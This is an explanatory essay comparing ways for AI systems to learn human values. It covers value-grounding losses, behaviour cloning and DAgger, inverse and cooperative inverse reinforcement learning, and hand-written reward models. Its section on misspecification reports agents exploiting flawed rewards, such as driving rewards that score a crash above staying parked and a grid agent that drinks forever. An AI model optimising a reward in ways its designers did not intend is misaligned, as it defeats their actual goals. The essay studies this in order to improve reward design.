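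Read literally, the formula allows any grounding with the highest coherence, and both groundings in the counterexample qualify. The nested form solves the problem only if ties go to the grounding on which the weights work best. The researchers seem to intend this, since they say their formulation promotes groundings compatible with linear weights.

A program cannot use gradient descent on coherence itself, because a count of errors does not change smoothly. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss instead and combines the losses into one total:

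total = choice loss + λ_1 × loss_1 + … + λ_m × loss_m

Here loss_1 is the average loss on the answers about the first value, and so on. Each λ is a *multiplier* that determines how heavily errors about one value count. A fixed multiplier would only set a trade-off between the two kinds of error. To give the value answers priority, the program changes the multipliers as it learns.

Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the networks and weights to lower the total. The second compares each value's coherence with its highest level so far. If coherence has fallen below that level, the multiplier rises in proportion to the drop; otherwise, the multiplier shrinks slightly.

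In the train-route study, the multipliers start at 0.01 and the rate of increase is 0.005. If the coherence of comfort falls from 0.95 to 0.90, with a loss of 0.6, its multiplier rises by 0.005 × 0.6, from 0.010 to 0.013. After 100 such steps without improvement, the multiplier would reach 0.31, and errors about comfort would count about thirty times as much as at the start. Eventually, correcting the comfort function lowers the overall loss more than getting a few more choices right. When the researchers kept the multipliers fixed at 0.01, the coherence of time fell from 100% to 64%.

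The standard method would raise each multiplier until its constraint was satisfied. The researchers set the constraint at zero loss on each value because they do not know in advance what loss corresponds to the highest coherence. But the Bradley-Terry loss never reaches zero with finite utilities, so the multipliers would grow forever and the program would keep widening the utility gaps between routes it already ranks correctly. The researchers avoid this by tying the increase in the multipliers to coherence.

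A weakness of the rule is that the best coherence seen so far may not be the best possible. If the comfort function gets stuck at 0.7 without ever having done better, its multiplier still shrinks, so the rule mainly protects coherence that the program has already achieved. This made no difference in the train-route study because coherence reached 1 in every run, but real answers from people who disagree about comfort would not allow a perfect score.

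The combined objective also contains what looks like a misprint. Both the preprint and the supplement to the 2026 paper subtract the multiplied value losses from the choice loss instead of adding them. Suppose the choice loss is 0.5, the multiplier is 1, and the comfort loss can be either 0.1 or 0.6. With a plus sign the totals are 0.6 and 1.1, so minimizing the total selects the smaller comfort loss. With a minus sign they are 0.4 and −0.1, so it selects the larger one. Training on the printed formula would therefore push the program toward wrong value answers, which contradicts the description in the text and the perfect coherence in the results. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a plus sign for the same kind of objective in their paper on context, so they must mean a plus sign here too.

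Simulations provide some evidence that giving priority to value answers helps. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared their method with PbMORL, an earlier algorithm that learns several reward functions from preferences but does not prioritize coherence. In the simulated driving task, their method's coherence on unseen comparisons was 0.88 for safety and 0.75 for comfort, against 0.75 and 0.65 for PbMORL. Representativeness was about the same, at 0.91 against 0.89, so the priority apparently did not reduce accuracy there. However, the simulated people had a common grounding and combined their values by a weighted sum, as the method assumes, so the result provides little evidence about people who do neither.

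### What the names are for

All this effort would be hard to justify just to predict choices, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also want an intermediate representation that someone can examine, which ordinary reward learning lacks. An engineer who doubts a recommendation can look up the route's scores and the traveller's weights. If the traveller cares less about fuel than the weights suggest, the engineer knows to correct the fuel weight.

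The weights are easy to read, but a neural network computes each score, and the researchers list the difficulty of interpreting these learned grounding functions among their method's limitations. Each network is labelled with the value its training answers were about, but finding out what it actually responds to requires testing it on routes that differ in one feature at a time.

Names also allow comparisons between people. If Ann's weight on comfort is 0.7 and Ben's is 0.2, and both weights apply to the same comfort scores, then Ann would give up more of the other values than Ben would for the same gain in comfort. If each of them had a separate comfort function, the two numbers would measure different things. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give this as a practical reason for assuming a shared grounding. A practical reason is not evidence that the assumption is true, but they also support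 it with examples such as autonomy and beneficence in medicine, where they think the meanings are largely agreed.

The third advantage is that the weights can change while the meanings stay the same. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose a model in which a person's weights depend on the context, such as whether a trip is for business or leisure, but the grounding does not. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, our traveller prefers route 2. Suppose that on business trips her weight on efficiency rises to 0.8. The utilities become −1.84 for route 1 and −1.92 for route 2, so the system should now recommend route 1, without relearning what efficiency means. The same model could also predict users' choices in situations they have not yet faced, or let them set their own weights. The researchers note that a flexible model might assign someone different weights at 9:00 and 9:01, and suggest limiting the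 number of contexts that can have their own weights. The paper presents only the design and leaves the experiments to future work.

This is probably the best argument for names, but joint fitting weakens it somewhat. The sampled people's choices helped determine the gaps between the scores, because the program searched for gaps that would work with their weights. A new user with very different weights inherits those gaps, which may suit her badly even if she agrees with every value comparison in the data, as the traveller did with the second grounding.

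### Earlier systems that learned from cases

Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build ethical reasoning into machines, had already tried to learn explicit principles from examples. In 2018, Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson described GenEth, a system that learns principles made up of *prima facie* duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them. According to Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, this approach takes judgements about which action is preferable, together with the actions' ethical features, and produces a general principle for preferring one action to another. The Andersons used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples.

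A rule of this kind can be easier to read than a neural network. For example, a rule might allow a care robot to override a patient's refusal only if the refusal would cause serious harm. Such a rule can also express a duty that takes priority over everything else, which a weighted sum cannot do in general. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues object that the learned principles may not correspond to actual human values and that the approach assumes everyone has the same preferences. GenEth therefore has no personal weights to train, and so no counterpart to the second kind of question. A single standard may be what people want for a hospital robot, but it is less suitable for choosing between a cheap train and a fast one.

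Manel Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues used user studies in healthcare to infer an alignment function for each of four bioethics principles, namely beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. These labels come from an established professional tradition, and the task is to determine what they mean in particular cases. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues count this as a form of value learning from highly structured demonstrations. In related work, *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) tunes a system towards different preferences in a delivery task and an emergency task where norms conflict. It does not model values explicitly, so its rewards have no value labels.

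*Value Learning for Value-Aligned Route Choice Modeling via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Bajo and colleagues, 2025) already separated the meanings of values from their weights. Its method learned both from observed behaviour. To learn what comfort meant, for example, it would have needed records of trips chosen for their comfort. In later work, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call this risky because rewards learned from such records may distinguish the best trips from the rest without ranking the rest correctly.

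## The case for imitation

If a person's values already show in what she does, a machine can serve them by acting as she would. A log of a driver's trips records the routes she took but not how she would rank the routes she passed up. The missing ranking is a serious gap for anyone who wants a full model of her values, but a navigation system that only has to pick the routes she would pick may not need it.

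People often do something well without being able to explain how. A cab driver may leave the main road two junctions before the traffic builds up and be unable to say why. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that in many domains, such as robotic grasping, it is simple to demonstrate the right behaviour but hard to design a reward function that produces it. Comparisons can also capture some of this skill, since people can recognise a good trip. But to answer a question about comfort alone, the driver has to divide his judgement into parts he may never have separated.

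Behaviour is also easy to record. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who covered over 100,000 miles in about 13,000 trips during twelve weeks of ordinary work. The Swiss train-route study had about 3,500 choices, and researchers had to ask for each one.

Finally, imitation does not require anyone to choose a list of values first. A system that copies a traveller who is frightened of heavy traffic will avoid the city centre as she does, even if no list includes her reason and she could not name it herself.

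Plausible guesses about what drivers want can be badly wrong. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, cite research on 102 drivers in which only 35% of 2,517 routes were the fastest according to a popular route planner. They also asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between the same two places in six situations, such as rush hour or after snow. No route had more than eight supporters in any situation, and 15 students changed their choice with the situation. Two of four commercial map services recommended a route that at most two students ever preferred. (The student data are answers to a survey, so they support learning from people in general rather than imitation in particular.)

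Logs also contain habits and mistakes, so imitation serves people's values only as far as they act on them.

### Copying actions directly

*Behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation, is ordinary supervised learning. Each moment in a log becomes a training example. The input is the state, such as the car's position, its destination and the traffic, and the correct output is the driver's action. The program fits a *policy*, a function that gives each available action a probability in each state. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave the driver's action. If she turned left, the loss is 0.22 for a policy that gave the left turn 80% and 2.3 for one that gave it 10%. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with all the actions at a junction in place of two alternatives.

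A system that learns to drive by imitation needs no reward function and no model of how traffic works. Language models learn in the same way when they predict the next word of a text, which Foster and colleagues treat as a case of imitation.

The difficulty is that a driver's log contains only the states she got herself into. Once the clone takes a wrong turn, it may be in a street where she never drives, and it has no examples of how to get back. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound on the damage. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the clone disagrees with the expert at a fraction ε of the steps along the expert's own trips. The bound takes three steps to derive:

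1. Until its first mistake, the clone visits the same states as the expert. Adding up the error rates of the T steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most Tε.
2. A trip without a mistake costs the same as the expert's. A trip with one can cost at most T more, if every step then goes as badly as possible.
3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T, or T²ε.

With an error rate of 1% over 50 steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most 0.5, and the extra loss is at most 25 out of a possible 50. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the extra loss would be at most 50 × 0.01, or 0.5.

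Nobody can improve this bound without further assumptions, because some problems reach it. Suppose the clone is wrong half the time at the first junction and never at the other 49. Its average error is still 1%, but if a wrong first turn ruins the whole trip, it loses 50 steps half the time, or 25 on average.

That is an extreme case. If the 1% applies evenly at every junction and the clone never recovers, the expected loss is about 11 steps. Ross and colleagues also give a formula from an example in sequence prediction. It applies, for example, to a program that should repeat its last output but flips it 1% of the time. A second flip undoes the first, and the formula gives about 9.4 wrong outputs in 50, still nearly twenty times the 0.5 expected from the 1% error rate alone.

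### Correcting the learner where it goes wrong

The obvious remedy is to collect examples in the states that the clone reaches. Ross and colleagues propose a method for this called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). First the expert drives, and the program fits a policy to her log. Then the policy drives, and the expert says what she would have done in each state it reached. The program adds these answers to the earlier data, fits a new policy to all of it, and repeats the process from the second step.

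The extra cost is then about uTε, plus a constant. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a wrong turn adds at most three steps to her trip, the main term is 3 × 50 × 0.01, or 1.5 instead of 25. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the trip, u can be as large as 50, and DAgger gains nothing. The comparison also slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε now includes errors in states that the learner reached through its own mistakes, and these may be harder to get right than the states on an expert's route.

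Ross and colleagues tested this in a racing game in which a kart can fall off a track floating in space. A human player supplied the correct steering, and the computer steered with a linear function of the game image. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more data, since the human's laps were all similar and never showed how to recover from a mistake. DAgger added one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds its kart never fell off. An earlier interactive method still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

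In a Super Mario game, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so its logs didn't show what to do right next to one. DAgger did much better than cloning, getting Mario about 3,000 units into stages that averaged about 4,250. In handwriting recognition, where only the previously predicted letter carried over to the next step, DAgger raised accuracy just from 83.6% to 85.5%.

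However, DAgger gives up much of what made imitation attractive. GPS logs take almost no effort to collect, but DAgger needs an expert to review the learner's mistakes and give the right action for each. A planning program can do this easily. A taxi driver might not be willing to, and his answers about situations he never gets into may not be very reliable, even if he is confident in them.

### When long tasks carry no extra penalty

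Foster and colleagues show that cloning can depend much less on T, the *horizon* of the task, than the bound suggests, so it may need less help.

Multiplying the per-step error by T gives the right chance of going wrong only when each bad trip contains a single mistake. Suppose instead that the clone is wrong at 1% of junctions because it gets 1% of trips wrong from start to finish. The chance of going wrong somewhere is then 1% rather than 50%, and the extra cost is at most 0.01 × 50, or 0.5. Foster and colleagues bound this chance for the whole trip. Logarithmic loss suits this because the losses at each step add up to the loss on the whole trip, so minimising it selects the policy that makes the recorded trips most probable. A policy that makes occasional mistakes everywhere conflicts with a large share of the trips, so a modest number of trips is enough to rule it out.

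For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, the extra cost is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded trips, |Π| is the number of policies the program chooses among, and R is the range of possible totals for a trip. With 1,000 trips, 1,000 candidate policies and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.085R. The horizon does not appear in the formula. If a trip earns a single score for arriving, R stays the same however long the trip is, and long tasks are no harder to learn than short ones. If a trip can lose one point at each of its T steps, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T, rather than to T squared as in the older analysis.

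The first of three conditions is that the same parameters govern every step, as in nearly all modern systems. With a separate rule for each step, the number of candidate policies grows so large that the quadratic penalty returns, and interactive correction can help. Foster and colleagues prove that when parameters are shared, no interactive method beats cloning in general, although one can still do better on particular problems, for example when the expert's first move is very hard to copy but a bad first move is easy to repair.

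The second condition is that the expert is consistent. If a driver takes one route on Monday and another on Tuesday, and nothing in the data explains why, the program has to treat the driver's policy as random. Errors then shrink with the square root of the number of trips, so halving them takes four times the data. When every step counts toward the total, the number of trips needed can again grow with the square of the horizon, and in the worst case interaction does not help. The number grows more slowly if no single action changes the total much.

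The third is that the program can represent the expert's policy. If it cannot, the remaining error may again grow with the horizon, depending on how one measures the mismatch. The racing kart program probably did not meet this condition, because a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image can hardly express how a person steers. It also minimised squared error rather than the logarithmic loss.

The experiments by Foster and colleagues fit the theory, but their design satisfied the third condition from the start, because the experts were neural networks and the imitators had the same architecture. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between imitator and expert did not noticeably grow with task length. It did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer strings require a more complex expert. Human drivers respond to things that no sensor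 logged and are not always consistent, so I would expect imitation of them to fall between the two bounds rather than reach the best case.

Learning from comparisons also has trouble with unfamiliar states. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that a program that fits a reward function to one batch of comparisons and then trains a policy on it may misgeneralise after deployment, so their method keeps collecting comparisons while the policy trains. DAgger uses much the same remedy, but has people name the right action instead of judging which of two trips is better. Which is easier depends on the task and the person. Someone who cannot drive can only judge trips, while a professional driver may find it quicker to demonstrate one. Chatbot developers commonly use both methods, training first on example answers that people wrote and then on comparisons of the model's own answers.

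### Inferring a reward from behaviour

A clone of last year's driving is of little use when a bridge closes and the driver's usual turns lead nowhere. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover the reward function behind the behaviour, so that a planner can apply it to the changed map. The version by Ziebart and colleagues, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that a route's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, and that

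P(route) = exp(reward of route) / sum of exp(reward) over all possible routes

With only two possible routes, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, but the data differ. A comparison sets one alternative against another that an interviewer picked, while a recorded trip counts as a choice over every other route the driver could have taken.

The program guesses the weights, computes how often a driver with those weights would visit each road, and compares her average features with those of the real driver in the log. It then raises the weight of any feature the real driver has more of, lowers the weight of any she has less of, and repeats.

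In the running example, route 1 scores −1.8 on time and −2.0 on fuel, and route 2 scores −2.1 and −1.2. Suppose the log contains ten trips, eight of them on route 2. The driver's average scores are then −2.04 for time and −1.36 for fuel. With both weights at 0.5, the model takes route 1 in 44% of trips, and its averages are −1.97 and −1.55. The driver scores 0.07 lower on time and 0.19 higher on fuel than the model, so a step of size 0.1 lowers the time weight to 0.493 and raises the fuel weight to 0.519. The loop ends when the model also takes route 2 in 80% of trips.

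*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that a system that matches the traveller's averages is guaranteed to match her average reward too. If her true weights on time and fuel are a and b, her average reward is −2.04a − 1.36b, whatever a and b are, and so is the average reward of any system with the same averages. The system therefore does as well as she does by her own values even if it has the weights wrong. This is useful because many rewards fit the same behaviour, so the weights usually can't be determined with certainty. The guarantee covers only the features on the list. If she also cares about the view and no feature measures it, the system can match her time and fuel exactly and still take her through a tunnel every day.

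Different patterns of behavior can match the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues imagine a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, then driving in circles on that trip. The maximum-entropy principle rules this out by requiring the model to match the totals while spreading probability as evenly as possible. Routes with equal reward then get equal probability. Some earlier models instead assigned probabilities at each junction. If three routes are equally good, but one begins with a left turn and the other two share a right turn before splitting, such a model gives the first route 50% and the others 25% each.

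The Pittsburgh network had over 300,000 road segments, which gives far too many routes to list. The program instead works backwards from the destination, adding up the weight of all the ways to reach it from each segment, and then forwards from the start to find how often the driver would use each road. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that the original algorithm gets these frequencies wrong in some problems. Its counterexample is a world in which every action leads to a random place, which is very different from a road map.

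Ziebart and colleagues described roads by 22 features and fitted one set of weights for all the drivers, using a fifth of the usable trips. On the other 7,403 trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route and 77.7% for the best competing form of inverse reinforcement learning. It matched at least nine tenths of the route on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest-route model. These are real gains, but the fastest route alone accounted for most of what the drivers did, and the model still matched less than nine tenths of the route on nearly half the trips. Using a single set of weights may be part of the reason, given how much the students disagreed.

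Someone still has to choose those 22 features, so the method requires a list of road characteristics instead of a list of values. The road list is usually easier to draw up, since a map already contains most of it. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) loosens this requirement by replacing the weighted sum with a neural network. The loop is unchanged, except that the difference in visit counts now adjusts the network's parameters.

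Adversarial imitation goes further by using a second network, the discriminator, to find the relevant differences. Given a state and an action, the discriminator estimates whether they came from the expert or the learner. The learner then practises, earning reward for actions that the discriminator attributes to the expert. If the driver makes a certain turn in 8 of every 100 steps and the learner makes it in 2, an ideal discriminator will attribute the turn to the driver with 80% confidence, so the learner has reason to make it more often. Training should end when the discriminator can do no better than chance. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, which use a similar contest to produce realistic images. Because the learner practises throughout, it also experiences the results of its own mistakes, without an expert having to correct each one. But the method needs a simulator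 or a safe place to practise, and the discriminator's score measures only similarity to the expert, so it reveals even less about her reasons than a list of road weights does.

### Aligned behaviour without readable values

Machine ethics researchers call a system an *implicit* moral agent if it behaves well but nobody can express its behaviour in ethical terms. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues put systems that learn by imitation or teaching in this group. A clone of the traveller takes the highway as she does, and if she chose it for comfort, its trips are comfortable. But the clone is only a function from states to actions, and no part of it measures comfort. Likewise, a system that copies how a good coordinator assigns volunteer work may be as fair as the coordinator without containing a fairness score that a volunteer could dispute.

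This may not matter to someone who just wants a good route, but it matters when the clone has to change. If the traveller starts to care more about fuel, the clone needs new demonstrations from her, not just a new weight. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues object more generally that people often cannot explain imitated behaviour in terms of the ethical principles behind it.

The objection applies fully to a clone but only partly to inverse reinforcement learning. Ziebart and colleagues could express their learned weights in seconds of driving time, including a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for each road segment, which discourages routes made up of many short roads. Anyone can read and change that number, but they can't tell from it whether drivers dislike such routes because they are stressful, risky or merely slow.

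### Is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning imitation?

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a notable example of implicit alignment, in which a machine learns human-aligned behaviour "through imitation and teaching". In the original paper, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a human and a robot play a game in which both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function's parameters, θ. The robot watches what she does, updates its beliefs about θ, and acts to increase her reward, which is rather different from copying her.

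The paper's first example rules out literal imitation. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, without starting to want coffee itself. A second example shows why the human may do better to teach than to demonstrate. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

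Let θ be 0.49, so that she likes staples slightly more. If she acts only for her own immediate reward, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that takes this as an expert demonstration infers that θ is below 0.5, acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gets 1.00, which is 0.02 less. The robot then infers that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, so she gains about four overall.

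In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit, 92 staples (two from her and 90 from the robot) are worth the same as 51 of each item. An expert demonstrator would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learned where the rewards lay on a grid by watching someone move around it. An expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A teacher visited the other good areas as well. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot did better on all three measures after watching the teacher. An algorithm played the human, so the experiment does not show that people would teach well. The result also makes easily collected driving logs less appealing,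 because drivers who do not know that a machine is learning from them have no reason to teach it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later made larger games of this kind solvable and dropped the assumption that the human acts rationally. The simulated humans still taught, and robots that interpreted their actions as teaching earned them more reward.

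"Imitation" is therefore a fair description of one special case. If the human only demonstrates and the reward is a weighted sum of features, the robot's best response is to match her feature totals, as in maximum-entropy learning. In general, though, the robot infers a reward and pursues it by means the human may not have, such as making 90 staples at once. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues are right that the robot extracts no representation of what any particular value means, but this is because nobody gave the parameters such meanings. In the office example, θ is a readable exchange rate between paperclips and staples. If the features were scores for comfort and fuel, the robot would be inferring the traveller's value weights, and she could teach it those weights by her choice of routes. The game offers no way to obtain the comfort score itself, which would have to come from answers about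 comfort or from an expert who writes it down.

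## The case for writing the value model by hand

An expert can write a comfort score for train trips in one line, for example by subtracting one point for each change and a tenth of a point for each minute of waiting. Anyone who reads that line can work out that a change counts as much as ten minutes of waiting. A passenger who uses a wheelchair can object that a change is much harder for her than that, and the railway can raise the penalty the same day. If a neural network had learned the score, the railway would have to collect new answers and retrain it, and could not easily tell what else the retraining had changed.

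The main argument for writing value models by hand is that a transport authority or hospital board answerable for a system's decisions can know what it approved, and critics can dispute a particular number. General principles do not allow this. McKinlay and colleagues point out that hundreds of AI guidelines exist but that they too often describe values in vague language, which developers have to interpret and may interpret inconsistently. Writing a formula also takes interpretation, but other people can read the result.

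California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report their miles per disengagement. A disengagement happens when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews the criticisms of this measure. It leaves out how difficult the roads were and how bad the averted outcome would have been. A cautious safety driver also makes the figure look worse while preventing collisions. Critics could find these flaws because the definition is short and public.

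A written model also needs no training data, so it can work on the first day of a new train line. And it can set absolute limits, whereas in a weighted sum a large enough saving of time makes up for a loss on any other value. A city that wants no through traffic past a school at closing time can delete those routes before the program adds up any scores.

### Surveys, norms, rewards and taxonomies

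The simplest hand-written model is a set of weights, which can come from a survey. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, use a 2020 consultation on energy policy in a Dutch municipality. Policymakers and a panel of 45 citizens drafted six options, and each participating resident divided 100 points among them. The researchers estimate each resident's value system from these data, then combine the results for the whole group. They also want a value system to include how far each option promotes or demotes each value, since people can disagree about that too. For example, black clothes show respect at a Western funeral, while Asian cultures favour white. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues object that methods based on value surveys are hard to scale up because they need so much human moderation.

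Weights can also come from the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. An expert compares the values in pairs and rates how many times as important one is as the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose a planner rates efficiency 3 times as important as sustainability and 5 times as important as comfort, and sustainability twice as important as comfort. For each value, the planner multiplies its three ratios (including 1 for the value against itself) and takes the cube root. This gives 2.47, 0.87 and 0.46, and dividing by the total gives weights of 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12. The ratings are slightly inconsistent, because the two involving sustainability imply that efficiency is 3 × 2 = 6 times as important as comfort, not 5. The method includes a test for whether such inconsistencies are too large. A more basic worry is that people may not be good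 at making these comparisons. Lera-Leri and colleagues argue that thinking about values in the abstract takes much effort, and that choosing between concrete options is easier and more informative.

Other hand-written models score rules instead of individual decisions. According to Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, Nieves Montes and Carles Sierra measure how well a rule serves a value by the outcomes it permits. This requires a *semantics function*, a formula for what the value means in the domain. For a tax rule, equality might be 1 minus the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone owns the same amount. If two citizens own 1 and 3 units, the Gini index is 0.25 and equality is 0.75. A tax that moves half a unit from the richer to the poorer citizen raises equality to 0.875. A program can simulate many tax rates and keep the one with the best score.

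Marc Serramia and colleagues select a set of norms, such as duties and prohibitions, to fit an ordered list of values. If a planner applies such a list strictly from the top, lower values matter only when the higher ones are tied. With efficiency first, route 1 would beat route 2 however much fuel it burned. This is a simple way to give one value absolute priority, but it is too rigid for most route choices.

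Manel Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues, whose healthcare studies inferred alignment functions from users, have also used hand-set ethical rewards in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error with several rewards at once. Their agent pursues its own goals while respecting norms and an ordered set of values. For example, suppose a delivery robot loses one point per step and would need five extra steps to help a fallen pedestrian, which earns an ethical reward of 1. The robot does better by driving on if the ethical weight is 4, and by stopping if it is 6. A designer who knows that the robot never loses more than five points by helping can therefore turn the weighted sum into a firm rule by setting the weight above 5. With a weight of 6, the rule would fail if the robot later needed ten extra steps to help someone.

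Osman and d'Inverno's *value taxonomies* break a value down into parts that a program can check. A general value such as fairness is at the top, its meanings in a particular context are below it, and measurable properties are at the bottom. In a community that shares out volunteer work, fairness might mean an equal workload, measured by whether anybody did more than twice the average number of tasks this month. The program checks the properties and combines the results upwards, taking into account each branch's importance. A volunteer who thinks the result is unfair can point to the branch she disagrees with.

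### A wrong proxy, a missing value and wrong units

All these models are open to *misspecification*, a gap between the written model and the values its author meant to express. One cause is a wrong proxy, since designers often reward something that usually accompanies good driving instead of good driving itself. In one racing game, the reward encouraged the car to stay near the centre of the track, and its designers admitted that this kept the car from taking the best line. Knox and colleagues found such rewards in at least 13 of 19 published papers on self-driving cars. Another paper penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. A system that optimizes such a reward more thoroughly may sacrifice more of what its designers wanted.

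The author can also leave a value out, intentionally or not, which gives it a weight of zero. If a reward counts progress towards the destination but not the passengers' experience, nothing in it discourages the car from accelerating and braking hard.

The third cause, wrong units, can occur even when every value is on the list and every measurement is correct. In the two-route example, suppose an engineer switches to a fuel unit twice as large, which halves the sustainability scores, but keeps the weights at 2 and 1:

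| | Efficiency | Sustainability, halved | 2 × efficiency + sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 (city centre) | −1.8 | −1.0 | −4.6 |
| Route 2 (highway) | −2.1 | −0.6 | −4.8 |

The totals were −5.6 and −5.4 before, so the recommendation flips from route 2 to route 1, although neither the routes nor the traveller has changed. In the old units, efficiency now counts four times as much as sustainability, which is above the threshold of about 2.7. Doubling the sustainability weight would correct the mistake. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such totals depend on the units, so a statement like "efficiency is twice as important" is incomplete unless it specifies them. Knox and colleagues propose using money as the common unit for driving rewards. This lets people judge each weight as a price, though some will object to putting a price on an injury.

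### How often experts get it wrong

Knox and colleagues tested published reward functions for driving by comparing each one's score for a car that stays parked with its score for a car that crashes halfway to its destination. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car. Of the nine reward functions whose totals they could estimate, seven scored the crash higher. This can happen if, for example, half a trip adds 10 points for progress and a crash subtracts only 5.

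They then worked out how much risk each reward function would accept. If p is the share of trips that end successfully, driving is exactly as good as staying parked when

score of parked car = p × score of successful trip + (1 − p) × score of crash

With scores of 0 for staying parked, 10 for success and −90 for a crash, p is 0.9, or nine successful trips per crash. If a full trip is 10 km and a crash happens halfway, the car drives 95 km per crash. None of the nine published functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Under the strictest function, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimated those teenagers do and still pass.

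These were research prototypes, and one of the nine was for a video game, so the result is not a forecast for real traffic. Designers can also reply that a heavy crash penalty would teach an untrained system to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty during training and raising it to its proper level as the driving improves.

The study also supports writing the value model by hand, since the researchers could calculate the accepted risk only because each reward was a formula. However, people can audit a hand-written model only if its owner publishes all of it. Only one of the ten papers the researchers studied most closely had described its problem thoroughly, and they had to write to the other nine research teams.

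In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning write rewards for a small grid world. The agent has to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. Participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A correct answer was 1 point whenever the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise, but 53% submitted rewards whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water.

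One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Each number looks reasonable, but the agent maximizes this reward by standing at the water and drinking forever. If food and water are nine steps apart, an agent that goes back and forth earns 10 points by eating for about ten steps before it becomes thirsty, loses 9 on the way to the water and gains at most 2.7 on the way back. That averages about 0.13 per step over the 28 steps, while staying at the water earns up to 0.3 per step. Most participants (83%) had thought about how good each situation was, but far fewer had thought about how the points would add up.

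The participants had only an hour and nearly all were students, so a careful team might do better, but a city's value model would need far more than four numbers. Trial and error is also normal practice. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% had used it for their latest reward. In the grid-world study, 22 participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts. Of these, 15 had passed over another that did much better with at least one standard learning algorithm. Checking rewards more systematically is difficult. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards except the manual checks by Knox and colleagues, and considers it impractical to search for loopholes by hand in something as complex as driving.

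### Treating the written model as evidence

One repair is to stop taking the written reward literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as evidence about what the designer wanted, in the light of the situations she had in mind when she wrote it. They assume that

P(written reward, given true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour)

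The behaviour in the formula is what the written reward produces in the designer's test environment, and β represents how good she is at designing rewards. Applying Bayes' rule to the formula gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose a designer writes weights of 2 for time and 1 for fuel, but tests them only on pairs of routes where the faster route also uses less fuel. Any positive weights would have passed her tests, so the ratio of 2 to 1 is weak evidence of what she wants. A system that takes this into account would be unsure which of routes 1 and 2 she prefers, since the answer depends on the ratio, and could ask her.

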